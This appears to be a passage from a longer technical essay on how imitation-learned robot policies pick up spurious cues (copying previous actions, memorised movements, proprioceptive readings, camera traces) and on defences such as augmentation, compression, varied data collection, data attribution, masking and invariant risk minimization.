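In imitation learning, the demonstrator's actions leave traces in the recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrates this with a car that has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light is on in almost every recorded frame of braking, so the rule "brake when the light is on" is nearly always right. On the road, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so a policy that follows this rule never starts braking. This is causal confusion, in which a policy acts on something that accompanied the expert's actions but didn't cause them.

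The same thing can happen without a dashboard light. Suppose a recording has 100 steps, and on 95 of them the expert repeats the previous action. A policy that always copies the previous action is right 95% of the time, but it misses all five changes, which may be the moments when a traffic light turns green or a pedestrian steps out. Another policy uses the view of the road, gets all five changes right and makes eight minor mistakes elsewhere. It is right only 92% of the time, so training favours the policy that copies.

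Testing a policy on unseen recordings doesn't reveal that it copies the previous action, because those recordings also contain the expert's previous actions. When the policy drives, it receives its own previous action instead, so it repeats its first action forever, and if that action was braking, the car never moves.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of several simulated tasks. In the Atari games, they printed it as a small symbol on the screen. With the symbol, a policy for Pong predicted the expert's actions in unseen recordings more accurately but scored fewer points when it played.

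They also point to an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game, in which one policy could see where the car had been and another couldn't. The policy with this history had lower error on unseen recordings (a perplexity of 0.83 compared with 0.99), but it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the policy with history also needed more than twice as many interventions.

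### Attempts to stop the copying

De Haan and colleagues' remedy doesn't require anyone to name the misleading input. For the Atari games, a network first learns to describe each picture with 30 to 50 numbers, each of which should represent a separate factor. The researchers then train one policy that can work with any subset of these factors hidden, and run it with different subsets hidden to see which factors to hide for the most reward. Thirty factors have over a billion subsets, so instead of trying them all, the method estimates how much each factor helps or hurts and adds up the estimates.

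In Pong, this method discarded the printed symbol and kept the ball and paddles, and the policy scored as well as one that had never seen the symbol. In two simpler control tasks, the method needed only tens of trial runs. But it needs either rewards from trial runs or an expert who can answer questions, and asking an expert didn't work in the Atari games. It also depends on the factors being properly separated. When the researchers deliberately mixed the inputs in one control task, performance fell both with rewards and with expert answers.

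Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the state in which a run begins, so they need neither rewards nor questions to the expert. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a factor that influenced the expert. They applied it to two small control problems, so it is unclear how well it would work with camera images.

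Leaving the previous action out of the inputs isn't enough, because a policy can often infer it from two successive observations. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the resulting failure the copycat problem. They studied it in six simulated robots whose policies could see joint positions but not speeds. The policies had good reason to use two observations, since the difference between them shows how fast a joint is moving.

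To measure copying, the researchers trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the network's error on the imitator's actions was about an eighth of its error on the expert's, so the imitator was much more repetitive than the expert. A two-legged robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same action when it should have bent, and some simulated cheetahs never started moving.

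Wen and colleagues' remedy is an adversary, a second network trained to predict the previous action from the policy's internal representation, while the policy is trained to make that prediction difficult. But the previous and next actions are usually similar, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove much of what the policy needs to predict the next one. The researchers therefore give the adversary the correct next action as well. Removing information that the next action already reveals then doesn't make the adversary's prediction any harder, so the policy learns to remove only the remaining information about the previous action. A further penalty discourages the policy from passing on any information it doesn't need.

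The table shows average rewards on three of the six robots. Dropout randomly hides parts of the past observation during training. In DAgger, the policy acts, and the expert provides the right action for the situations the policy reaches.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from one observation | 275 | 363 | −38 |
| Imitation from two observations | 293 | 592 | 820 |
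| Two observations with dropout | 223 | 283 | 406 |
| Method of de Haan and colleagues | 145 | 474 | 714 |
| Method of Wen and colleagues | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| DAgger, 1,000 expert queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

The adversary did much better than the other methods that used only recordings. Its results also show that training error can be very misleading. On Hopper, a version that used only the adversary predicted the expert's actions with about ten times the error of ordinary imitation, but earned more than twice the reward.

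This remedy works only for a cue that someone has already identified, since the researchers had to specify the cue for the adversary. They also report that the improvement wasn't yet significant when the policy received images instead of joint positions.

Knowing the usual cue can even lead to the wrong repair. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test for copying on newer policies. Older policies, which predict a single best action, still repeated themselves more than the demonstrators did. Diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, had the opposite fault, because their actions depended much less on earlier ones than the demonstrators' did.

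Torne and colleagues therefore trained diffusion policies to predict their past actions along with future ones, which forces them to keep the information that Wen and colleagues had tried to remove. With long histories, success rates tripled on average. This result may depend on other choices. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that policies with this extra training task didn't always succeed, and that freezing the image encoder produced some of the benefit. Still, an engineer who assumed that every imitation policy copies its past actions too much could easily make a diffusion policy worse.

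### Robots that repeat the training movement

A real robot can't replay a sequence as exactly as the Brute, but it can come close if the objects always start in nearly the same places. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot policies, has this weakness because its test tasks are the training tasks with slightly different starting positions. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three vision-language-action models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, after making larger changes.

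Models that had scored over 90% on the original tasks often failed almost completely. When a can of soup replaced a bottle of salad dressing, the arm picked up the soup. When the bottle was removed, the arm closed its gripper on the empty space where it had been. The arm made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded when an object was moved by more than 0.2 units in the simulator, while the newer π0.5 still succeeded with shifts of about 0.4. In one group of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the others never did.

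These failures suggest that the models had memorised movements, but they don't show what triggers a movement, which could be the layout of the scene or the position of the arm. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), researchers told a policy to pick a different fruit but left the scene unchanged. The arm reached for the original fruit in all ten attempts. The researchers also swapped the positions of the fruits while keeping the instruction, and concluded from both tests that the policy followed the layout it had memorised.

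*APT* (2026) describes an imbalance in the training data that makes instructions easy to ignore. A recording with 300 steps contains 300 pairs of images and actions but only one instruction. If each scene comes with a single task, the image determines what to do, and the policy can reach a low training error without using the instruction.

The arm's own progress may be an even stronger cue. In *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave π0 and π0.5 a new instruction after the arm had committed to a task. The models switched successfully at most 1.2% of the time. Usually the robot finished the old task or froze. When the researchers moved the arm to a position from which it would normally approach the new object and let the same policy continue, success rose to 93.1% without further training. The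 policies could do the new task, but they didn't start it while the arm was in the middle of the old one.

The most direct test of proprioceptive readings comes from Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*. They fine-tuned π0 on 300 recordings of a robot putting a pen into a holder on a table 80 cm high. At that height, the policy succeeded in all 30 attempts. It failed in all 30 attempts at 72 cm and all 30 at 90 cm.

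The researchers then kept the policy unchanged but shifted its height reading by the change in the table's height. The policy now succeeded every time at both heights, so the earlier failures came from the height reading and not from trouble locating or grasping the pen. The policy had learned to match each movement to an absolute position of the gripper.

Recording more varied data helped less than one might expect. The researchers spread 300 recordings over ten table heights between 75 and 84 cm, but the resulting policy succeeded only 11.7% of the time at 72 and 90 cm. Adding random errors of up to 5 cm to the height reading during training gave a success rate of 63.3%. A policy trained without any proprioceptive readings reached 98.3%.

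These comparisons used wide-angle cameras on the robot's wrist, which helped the policy work without the readings. The policy also had to output movements relative to the gripper's current position. When it output absolute positions, it failed at every new height even without the readings, because the actions then contained the memorised heights.

The same change helped with harder tasks. When one or both arms were moved sideways by 15 cm, removing the readings raised success at folding a shirt from 18% to 83%. It also raised a larger robot's success at fetching a bottle from a refrigerator in a new place from 12% to 78%. On the standard LIBERO tasks, however, π0 averaged 93.8% with the readings and 94.5% without them, so the difference barely showed on that benchmark.

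Proprioception is not always harmful. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) notes that some studies found clear benefits from combining it with vision, while others found little gain or a loss. Earlier researchers blamed the poor results on either overfitting or causal confusion. Zhao and colleagues recorded the first set of demonstrations at a single height, which made the gripper's absolute position an unusually good cue.

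### What edited images leave unchanged

Recolouring every frame of a recording changes neither the order of the actions nor the time at which they happen. If t is the step number and aₜ is the action at that step, every edited copy contains the same sequence of actions as the original. The probability

p(aₜ | aₜ₋₁, t)

is therefore the same before and after augmentation, however many copies the software makes. A policy that copies the previous action still scores 95% on all of them. This applies to targeted edits of a mug's colour and to broad ones such as cropping or adding noise.

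Peng and colleagues' search procedure would have the same difficulty with the pen, because the height reading isn't in the picture. The owner would see the arm miss a pen on a slightly lower table and might reasonably blame the pen or the lighting.

Image augmentation could even increase a policy's reliance on its other inputs. Suppose a policy estimates the next movement from both the picture and the joint readings, and the errors of the two estimates are independent and equally large. The best combination gives each estimate a weight of 0.5. If augmentation doubles the typical error of the estimate from the picture, its variance quadruples, and the best weights become 0.2 for the picture and 0.8 for the readings. Real policies are more complicated, and none of these experiments tested for this effect, but the example gives a reason to check for it after heavy augmentation.

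Editing the image can still work when a cue about time is visible, as when a black rectangle covered the Sonic timer. Hiding parts of the image might also help if the layout of a scene triggers a memorised movement, and *MaskVLA* (2026) proposes visual masking against this kind of memorisation. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, shuffle neighbouring positions in a network's internal representation of the scene, which makes it harder to rely on a cloud's exact position. They report that agents do better on unseen levels of several games. But shuffling doesn't change how long the agent has been playing or what it just did.

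A policy that infers its last action from two frames is a harder case. Shifting each frame by a different random amount would partly hide the robot's movement and make the last action harder to copy, but it would also hide how fast everything else is moving, which the policy may need to know. The simulated cheetah scored 820 with two observations and −38 with one, even though two observations made copying possible.

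Changes to the sequence or the readings can affect these cues directly, as sticky actions and the random errors in the height reading did. Someone could also vary the speed of the coffee machine in new recordings, so that elapsed time no longer predicts when the cup is full. But a policy sometimes needs to track elapsed time, such as when the robot has to steep tea for four minutes and can't see how strong it is.

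## Changing the data or the inputs without naming the cue

Sticky actions stopped the Brute without anyone having to identify the cue it used. Some defences for pictures and recordings also change so much at once, or withhold so much from the policy, that they may remove a cue nobody thought of. But these defences still require someone to decide how strongly to compress a picture, who should record what, which runs count as failures or which objects matter.

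### Corruption and compression

Random corruption adds noise or blur to training pictures, crops them or changes their colours, regardless of what they show. People choose the kinds of corruption and their strength but don't need to suspect a particular cue. Ramos and colleagues found that such edits can weaken traces of image processing that nobody had listed.

Adding noise works poorly against a cue that covers a whole picture. A network could detect the faint pattern in the mug pictures by adding up thousands of pixels, and most of the noise would cancel in the same sum. To make the noise as strong as the signal, its standard deviation would have to rise from 10 levels to 64, a quarter of the range from black to white. That would also obscure much of the mug, and a classifier could still use the pattern to guess the side correctly about 69% of the time.

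Compression is more selective. *Shield* (2018), which used JPEG to remove adversarial perturbations, explains that the format suppresses high frequencies most because they contribute less to what people perceive. Compression is therefore a promising defence against imperceptible cues.

Suppose JPEG rounds the strength of one wave pattern to the nearest multiple of 40, and a cue adds 5 to that strength in every picture with the mug on the left. If the strength otherwise stays between −10 and 10, as it might for fine detail in a smooth picture, it rounds to 0 with or without the cue, so compression removes the cue. But if the strength varies evenly between −200 and 200, the extra 5 pushes one picture in eight up to the next multiple. The average still rises by 5, so a network that combines many such patterns could recover the cue. Compression is therefore best at removing faint cues at frequencies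 where the picture's own signal is weak.

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested simple compression on 12 kinds of planted imperceptible changes. On average, compression restored accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures to 81.73%, about 13 points below what Yu and colleagues got from normal training. The gap could come from surviving cues, detail lost in compression, or differences between the studies.

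No single kind of compression was best for every cue. Greyscale conversion worked on cues in broad areas of colour, and JPEG worked on cues in fine detail. An engineer who can't see the cue could try both and keep whichever scores better, but this only works if the test pictures lack the cue. If the test pictures come from the same cameras as the training pictures, leaving the cue in will give a better score.

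Some planted cues, such as those of Liu and colleagues, also survive broad edits. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) studies attackers who plant a trigger, a pattern that makes a network give the answer they want. Compressing the pictures made earlier invisible triggers fail. The paper's attack uses compression as the trigger. It compresses the poisoned pictures according to a special map of regions and the other pictures uniformly. This trigger survives a second round of compression much better than the earlier ones, although its success depends on the quality setting and the choice of regions.

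Cameras don't adapt to defences as attackers do, so this is weak evidence about how often natural traces survive. But it means an engineer can't assume that compressing every picture with JPEG has removed a cue.

Corruption also does more harm when the task depends on the information it destroys. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested a mobile robot that had to pick up a named object. The objects included a blue bag of chips and a green one, which would be much harder to tell apart in greyscale. Likewise, strong compression removes the fine detail a robot needs to thread a needle.

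Milder corruption made this robot better at coping with new table textures. Random changes to brightness, colour and contrast helped, and so did random cropping, which surprised the researchers because cropping shifts the image without changing any texture. A broad edit can evidently help with features it wasn't chosen to address.

### Randomising the scene

Domain randomization varies the scene rather than the rendered image, usually in a simulator. Xie and colleagues built a simulator with 11 adjustable factors, including lighting, textures, distracting objects and the positions of the camera and table. They measured how far a policy's success rate fell when one factor took a new value. The largest drop was about 0.4 with 5 training environments and below 0.1 with 100.

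This requires a list of what to vary and sensible ranges for each factor, but nobody has to diagnose which of the 11 factors a policy is misusing. When Xie and colleagues trained and tested on wider ranges of camera and table positions, the drop in success grew. Policies trained on more varied environments also did slightly worse on the training environments themselves. Factors that the simulator's programmers left out stay fixed. If they didn't model a lens, for example, no setting will vary its colour fringes.

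Tong and colleagues did something similar with real recordings. They gave an image editor short descriptions such as "dusk", and a video generator then applied the new look to a whole recording from every camera. Trained on real recordings alone, π0 picked up a toy in 5% of attempts against a new background. Adding the generated recordings raised this to 85%. Each condition had only 20 attempts, and the policy trained with generated recordings did better against new backgrounds than in the original setting (70%). Small differences therefore mean little, but the improvement from 5% to 85% is far too large to be chance.

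The generator redraws most surfaces, whether or not anyone suspects they contain a cue, but it follows the outlines in the original video to keep the robot's movements the same. A cue in an object's outline would therefore probably survive.

More generated data was not always better. Tong and colleagues scored policies for folding clothes on how closely their predicted movements matched the real ones, in familiar and unfamiliar scenes. The score fell from 60 with two generated recordings for every real one to 37 with three, then rose to 54 with four. They attribute the drop to too much synthetic data destabilising training, but since the score rose again with even more, the drop may partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

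### Recordings from many places

Instead of editing recordings, engineers can collect them from people who set things up differently. Suppose several laboratories each record the same two tasks, and for each task a laboratory happens to put its lamp on the left or the right, with equal probability. In one laboratory, there is a 50% chance that the lamp is on different sides for the two tasks and so identifies the task. The chance that it does so in the same direction in all k laboratories is

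2 × (1/4)ᵏ

With five laboratories, the chance that a given detail identifies the task in the pooled recordings is one in 512. If 1,000 details of the setup vary in this way, about 500 will identify the task in one laboratory's recordings, but only about two will in the pooled recordings. Nobody has to know what the details are. Many of the other details will still match the task in most of the laboratories, so pooling weakens these cues but doesn't eliminate them.

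The calculation assumes that every laboratory records both tasks. If each one records a single task, adding laboratories doesn't help. Xing and colleagues found that the sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment share very few instructions, which puts these datasets closer to this case. The laboratories must also choose independently where to put the lamp. If they all follow the same guide, five laboratories are no better than one.

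Xie and colleagues trained a robot policy on more than 115,000 demonstrations of 13 skills, recorded with over 100 objects at three tables in three locations. The data varied widely in some ways and not at all in others. The robot picked up the right object 91.7% of the time in familiar conditions, 88.9% with new backgrounds, 83.3% with new lighting and 80.6% with new distracting objects. But its success rate fell to 52.8% with a new table surface and 45.8% with a new camera angle.

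A new table surface did much more harm than a new background. The patterned paper doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers used the same paper for both. One reason may be that the recordings showed many backgrounds but only three tables. This is probably not the whole reason, because new table textures were also harder in the simulator, where tables and backgrounds were equally varied.

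The result for the camera is easier to explain because the robot held its head at the same angle in every recording, so an object's position in the picture was always a good guide to where to reach. Recording more objects and locations could not weaken this regularity because the head angle stayed the same. Xie and colleagues suggest keeping the camera and table as constant as possible. This is good advice for a factory, but it doesn't much help someone who moves a robot into their own kitchen.

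Recordings of unrelated tasks also helped. Only 35.2% of the demonstrations came from the same setting as the tests, and the rest showed other tasks, such as opening a fridge or operating a cereal dispenser. A policy trained without those other tasks did about as well on the original tasks but noticeably worse when conditions changed. The researchers also trained a policy on a smaller mixed dataset, with only as many demonstrations as came from the test setting. It did about as well as the policy trained on the test setting alone under most changes, even though its data contained far fewer examples of picking things up. With new distracting objects, however, it succeeded 44.4% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the other policy.

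These tests used unfamiliar surfaces and camera angles, not ones that had appeared with a different task in training. They therefore show how well the robot handles new conditions, but not whether a misleading cue would send it to the wrong object.

In one simulation in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) generated 200 recordings of a robot putting a cube on a mat to the left, always with a brown background, and 200 of it using a mat to the right, always with a white background. When they swapped the backgrounds, π0 and π0.5 followed the background instead of the instruction in every attempt. The dataset was fairly large for two tasks, but each side always appeared with the same background. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that more data reduces the problem only if it adds the relevant variation.

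The amount of variation needed also depends on the network. Another test paired each of two tasks with its own camera viewpoint. When the viewpoints were swapped, π0 attempted the wrong task 99% of the time. The smaller SmolVLA never attempted the wrong task, but it completed the right one in only 10% of attempts.

### Finding the recordings behind a failure

After a policy fails, engineers can search for the demonstrations that led to the failure. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) adapted it to robots in *CUPID*.

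They first run the policy several times and mark each run τ with R(τ) = 1 for success or −1 for failure. For each demonstration ξ, they then estimate s(ξ, τ), which is how much giving ξ slightly more weight in training would increase the log-probability of the actions the policy took in that run. An approximation based on gradients (how the training error changes with the network's weights) makes this possible without retraining the policy for every demonstration. Apart from a constant, the demonstration's score is

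score(ξ) = average over runs of R(τ) · s(ξ, τ)

Suppose the robot succeeds in two runs and fails in three. For one demonstration, s is 0.1 in each success and 0.4 in each failure, so its score is (2 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.4) / 5 = −0.2. The demonstration itself succeeded, but training on it encouraged the actions in the failed runs more than those in the successful ones. The engineers can remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores and train again.

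Agia and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that had to pull a book from a shelf. The arm was supposed to pull vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally otherwise. The training data contained equal numbers of both movements, but each occurred more often with one background colour. The policy succeeded in only 44% of runs with a white background, which had mostly accompanied horizontal pulls in training, because it often pulled horizontally despite a book on top, and that book fell.

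The method traced these failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls with a white background. Rebalancing the data raised success from 11 of 25 runs (44%) to 21 of 25 (84%).

A competing method trained classifiers to distinguish successful runs from failed ones and wrongly identified the extra book on top as the cause of failure. The background was white in every run, so it couldn't distinguish successes from failures, but the extra book could. A person comparing videos of the runs might make the same mistake. CUPID avoided it by using the training data, where the background did vary.

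The background was a visible cue, but the calculation doesn't require a person to see it. In another experiment, the robot had to tuck a bin under a receptacle, and the researchers imperceptibly changed the distribution of weight inside the bin, which made sliding it unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. After curation, the policy picked the bin up more often, and success rose to between 84% and 88%. The imperceptible change was to the task rather than to a cue, but the result shows that the method can find a repair without anyone seeing what changed.

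However, the failure has to occur in the test runs. If an engineer tests the factory robot only with the original cameras, the camera pattern still predicts the right answer, and the demonstrations from which the robot learned it may score well. Someone must also judge every run and decide how many demonstrations to remove.

Removing data can rebalance a cue only if the data contain exceptions to it. The factory recordings contain none, so any subset that includes both sides keeps the perfect correlation between camera and side. The engineer would have to record new demonstrations, although the scores might suggest which kind.

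A repair may also fix only the condition someone tested. Suppose the 160 bookshelf demonstrations are split evenly between horizontal and vertical pulls. Of the horizontal pulls, 60 have a white background and 20 a dark one, while 20 of the vertical pulls have a white background and 60 a dark one. Removing 40 horizontal pulls with a white background leaves 20 of each movement on white. But vertical pulls still outnumber horizontal ones three to one on dark, so the policy may still use the background there. If all the test runs used a white background, nobody would see that failure.

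The calculation takes about as much computing as training the policy. The ranking of demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 runs on two simpler simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. On one task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance, but on another, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents the same approach as a way to interpret policies as well as repair them. This might help with cues people can't see. If most of the harmful demonstrations came from one camera, an engineer could notice that in the file records even though the pictures looked normal. Agia and colleagues leave it to future work to explain what the influential demonstrations have in common.

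### Naming what matters

A person can also list what the policy should use, then withhold everything else or discourage the policy from using it. For the factory robot, this list might contain the mug, the gripper and the instruction. A list of things to ignore would have to include tablecloths, shadows, lens fringes, compression and any cues nobody has thought of.

The simplest version is a mask, which covers the irrelevant parts of a picture so that a change in the tablecloth can't affect the policy. Keypoints go further and replace the picture with the coordinates of a few chosen places, such as the rim and handle of a mug. Four keypoints in three dimensions give the policy 12 numbers instead of thousands of pixels. Colour and texture can no longer affect the policy directly, but errors in locating the points still can. If the tracking software always places the handle slightly too high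 in pictures from one camera, the coordinates still contain information about which camera took the picture.

*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels to direct a robot policy toward the relevant parts of an image. The name refers to the fovea, the small part of the eye that sees the finest detail. An annotator clicks on the relevant objects in one frame, and software extends the selection through the recording. The resulting masks give each pixel a relevance between 0 and 1, which allows for uncertain boundaries and partly hidden objects. A small network then learns to predict the masks from a picture and an instruction.

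The researchers use the predicted masks only during fine-tuning. After that, the robot receives the full picture. A vision-language-action model assigns attention weights to the patches of a picture. The training penalty is the sum of the squared differences between each patch's share of the attention and its share of the mask. When this penalty would interfere with learning the actions, the software removes the conflicting part. This happened 11,152 times in 20,000 training steps.

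Sun and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 300 recordings for each of five real tasks. They tested it 30 times in the familiar scene and 30 times in a changed one. For most tasks, they changed the scene by adding a few irrelevant objects, such as socks on the table. For the clothes-storing task, they opened a cabinet door that had always been closed in training. The table gives success rates in per cent, without and then with the masks.

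| Task | Familiar scene | Changed scene |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling a drawer | 73 / 83 | 30 / 67 |
| Assembling a lamp | 57 / 67 | 20 / 53 |
| Assembling a table | 40 / 50 | 13 / 37 |
| Folding cloth | 67 / 73 | 47 / 57 |
| Storing clothes in a closet | 63 / 70 | 23 / 53 |

The masks helped in every case and also improved success in simulation with four different models. These gains are good evidence that the method reduces distraction. However, all the changes were visible to people, and the researchers did not test a cue that pointed to the wrong action.

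Sun and colleagues also report that the overlap between π0.5's attention and human labels rose from 0.17 to 0.93 in familiar scenes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Training rewarded the network for this overlap, so the increase isn't independent evidence that the policy stopped using the background.

Guiding a policy's attention may not stop it from relying on a misleading cue. Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention to the whole picture to make policies rely more on the instruction. In every model, the instruction then influenced the internal representation of the action much more than the picture did. Yet π0 still followed the misleading viewpoint in 68% of mismatched attempts and π0.5 in 79%. The researchers conclude that attention is an incomplete measure of how information flows through a network. An image encoder can mix information from different parts of a picture, so the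 numbers that describe the mug may already contain information about the tablecloth. Covering the tablecloth before the picture enters the network prevents this, but guiding attention afterwards might not.

### Cues inside the permitted region

Even a perfect mask leaves the relevant object visible, and that object can have a spurious cue too. Gerigk and colleagues recorded a real robot moving a green cup to the right and a purple cup to the left. When they swapped the instructions, a variant of SmolVLA with an older vision-language model succeeded in 57.5% of attempts and followed the colour in 17.5%. In a second version of the test, a blue towel also appeared in the background whenever the cup was purple. When both cues were misleading, the same kind of policy followed them every time and never succeeded.

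Masking the background would remove the towel but not the colour of the cup, so it might make the second situation more like the first. That would be a large improvement, but a person would still have to name colour to deal with the rest. The researchers trained only one policy per condition, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Camera patterns can also survive inside a mask. If the mug fills a quarter of the picture in the earlier example, 1,024 pixels remain. The signal from the faint pattern falls from 6.4 to 3.2 times the noise, which is still enough to identify the camera about 95% of the time. If the mug fills only a sixteenth of the picture, accuracy falls to about 79%. A tight mask weakens the cue, but most of the cue remains if the robot needs a close view of the mug. Because the mask normally includes the arm, the policy can also still use the arm's position to follow a memorised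 movement.

Restricting the input too much can hide objects the robot needs to see. If nobody lists the glass of water next to the mug, a strict mask may hide the glass, and the robot may then knock it over. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when it is unclear what is relevant. They treat the cabinet door as a distraction, for example, but in a narrower room the arm might have to avoid it.

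People also leave things off short lists, as three of the five participants in Peng and colleagues' pilot did. If they leave out something the robot always needs, the robot usually fails straight away, so an engineer can find the mistake. Leaving out something that matters only occasionally, such as a person's hand near the gripper, is more dangerous.

The same problem arises when engineers remove an entire sensor. Zhao and colleagues' robot worked better at new table heights when it received no readings of its own position, but Gerigk and colleagues point out that permanently dropping an input removes information that other tasks may need.

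### The trade-offs with targeted augmentation

All four approaches reduce the need to name a cue, but they require different work and miss different cues. In the table, corruption includes compression and domain randomization.

| Defence | What people must provide | What it can miss | What the policy may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted augmentation | A list of irrelevant features and a tool that can change them | Any cue off the list | Useful features listed by mistake |
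| Broad corruption | Kinds of change and their strength | Cues that the changes don't reach | Fine detail, colour or accuracy in familiar scenes |
| Varied collection | Recordings of every task from independent sources | Habits that all sources share | Useful differences between sources |
| Data attribution | Judged runs in which the policy fails | Cues that never fail in the tests or have no exceptions in the data | Useful demonstrations |
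| Restricted input | A list or labels of what matters | Cues inside the permitted input | Anything relevant that is off the list |

Compression takes the least human effort, since one setting can apply to millions of pictures. Varied collection probably takes the most, but it is the only one of the four methods that can add real examples that combine mugs, cameras and sides of the table in new ways. Targeted augmentation is hard to improve on when someone already knows the cue. Recolouring twenty recordings takes much less work than finding five laboratories, and it damages the data less than turning every picture grey.

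The factory robot would benefit from a combination of methods. A mask could remove the tablecloths even if nobody had noticed their colours, and recolouring could deal with the mugs. An engineer could try compression for the camera pattern, but it would be safer to record mugs on both sides with both cameras. The engineer would only need to suspect that the choice of camera might matter, without knowing that the pattern exists.

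## Training objectives that look for invariance without a named cue

Some training methods use environment labels, which identify only the source of each example, such as where and when a recording was made. An engineer can assign these labels without knowing what differs between the environments. The methods discourage the network from using features whose relationship with the right answer changes from one environment to another. Because the software makes this comparison, nobody has to perceive or name the cue.

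### The coloured digits

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a standard test of this idea, built from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The task is to decide whether a digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape correctly predicts its label 75% of the time. They then coloured every digit red or green. Colour correctly predicts the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test.

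When the two training environments are pooled equally, colour predicts the correct label 85% of the time. The best rule is then to follow colour whenever colour and shape disagree, but this rule would score 10% in the test. A network with ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% in the test.

Comparing the two environments shows that colour's reliability changes from 80% to 90%, while shape's stays at 75%. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) treats a network as two parts, a representation of the input and a classifier that uses it, and requires the same classifier to be the best possible one in both environments. A representation of shape alone meets this requirement because the best classifier is 75% confident in both environments. A representation of colour alone does not, because the best classifier is 80% confident in one environment and 90% confident in the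 other.

That requirement is hard to impose exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. The network Φ minimises

sum over environments e of Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)²

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies the network's output. The derivative is zero if slightly changing the network's confidence would not reduce its loss. With the standard logarithmic loss, a rule that follows colour with 85% confidence has a derivative of +0.087 in the first environment, where it is overconfident, and −0.087 in the second, where it is underconfident. A rule that follows shape with 75% confidence has a derivative of zero in both.

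The squares of these numbers are small, so the weight λ has to be about 19 before the shape rule gets a better total than this colour rule. The penalty can't replace the loss altogether, because a network that always gives the same uninformative answer also has a penalty of zero.

IRM scored 66.9% in the test. A network that received the digits in greyscale scored 73.0%, so IRM came fairly close to what someone who knew the cue could achieve by removing it.

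*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) compares the environments more simply, by penalising the variance of the network's risk (its average loss) between them. Suppose the objective to minimise is the average error rate plus β times the variance. The colour rule is wrong 20% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other, which gives an average of 0.15 and a variance of 0.0025. The shape rule is wrong 25% of the time in both, so its variance is zero, and its objective is lower than the colour rule's if β is more than 40. Equal risk isn't always the right aim, because if one factory's pictures are blurrier, even a policy that looks only at the mug will make more mistakes there.

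### What shuffling destroys

Suppose someone shuffles the two sources together and splits them in half. Colour is right 85% of the time in both halves, and the derivative for the colour rule is zero in both. Colour now looks as stable as shape and has a lower loss, so training with either penalty favours colour, the wrong feature.

Dataset makers routinely shuffle their data. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the original handwriting for MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and that the makers of the dataset carefully mixed it. Mixing makes the training and test data more alike, but it discards information about what was stable across writers. Pooling robot recordings would lose the same kind of information if nobody kept track of which laboratory each one came from.

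Even careful labels help only if the cue's reliability varies between sources. If a camera pattern predicted the side of the mug 85% of the time in every factory, comparing factories would not show that the pattern was spurious. A method may also need many sources. One of Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantees for linear models requires the number of sources to grow with the number of parameters in the representation. Two sources were enough for the digits, but the researchers couldn't prove a similar guarantee for nonlinear networks.

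### Guessing the groups from a model's mistakes

When the training data has no labels for a spurious cue, a first model's mistakes may show where the cue fails. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a network briefly, then train a second network with the examples the first got wrong repeated many times. They expect the first network to learn an easy cue and therefore to fail on examples where that cue is misleading.

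One test uses Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training pictures but 19.1% of the first network's mistakes. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 72.6% with ordinary training to 86.7%. A method that used the background label for every training picture reached 91.4%.

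The coloured digits show why the number of repetitions matters. A first network that follows colour is wrong on 15% of the pooled examples. If the second network's training data contain each of these about 5.7 times, colour is right half the time and becomes useless, while shape is still right 75% of the time. With 20 copies of each, colour is wrong 78% of the time, so predicting the opposite of the colour rule works better than using shape.

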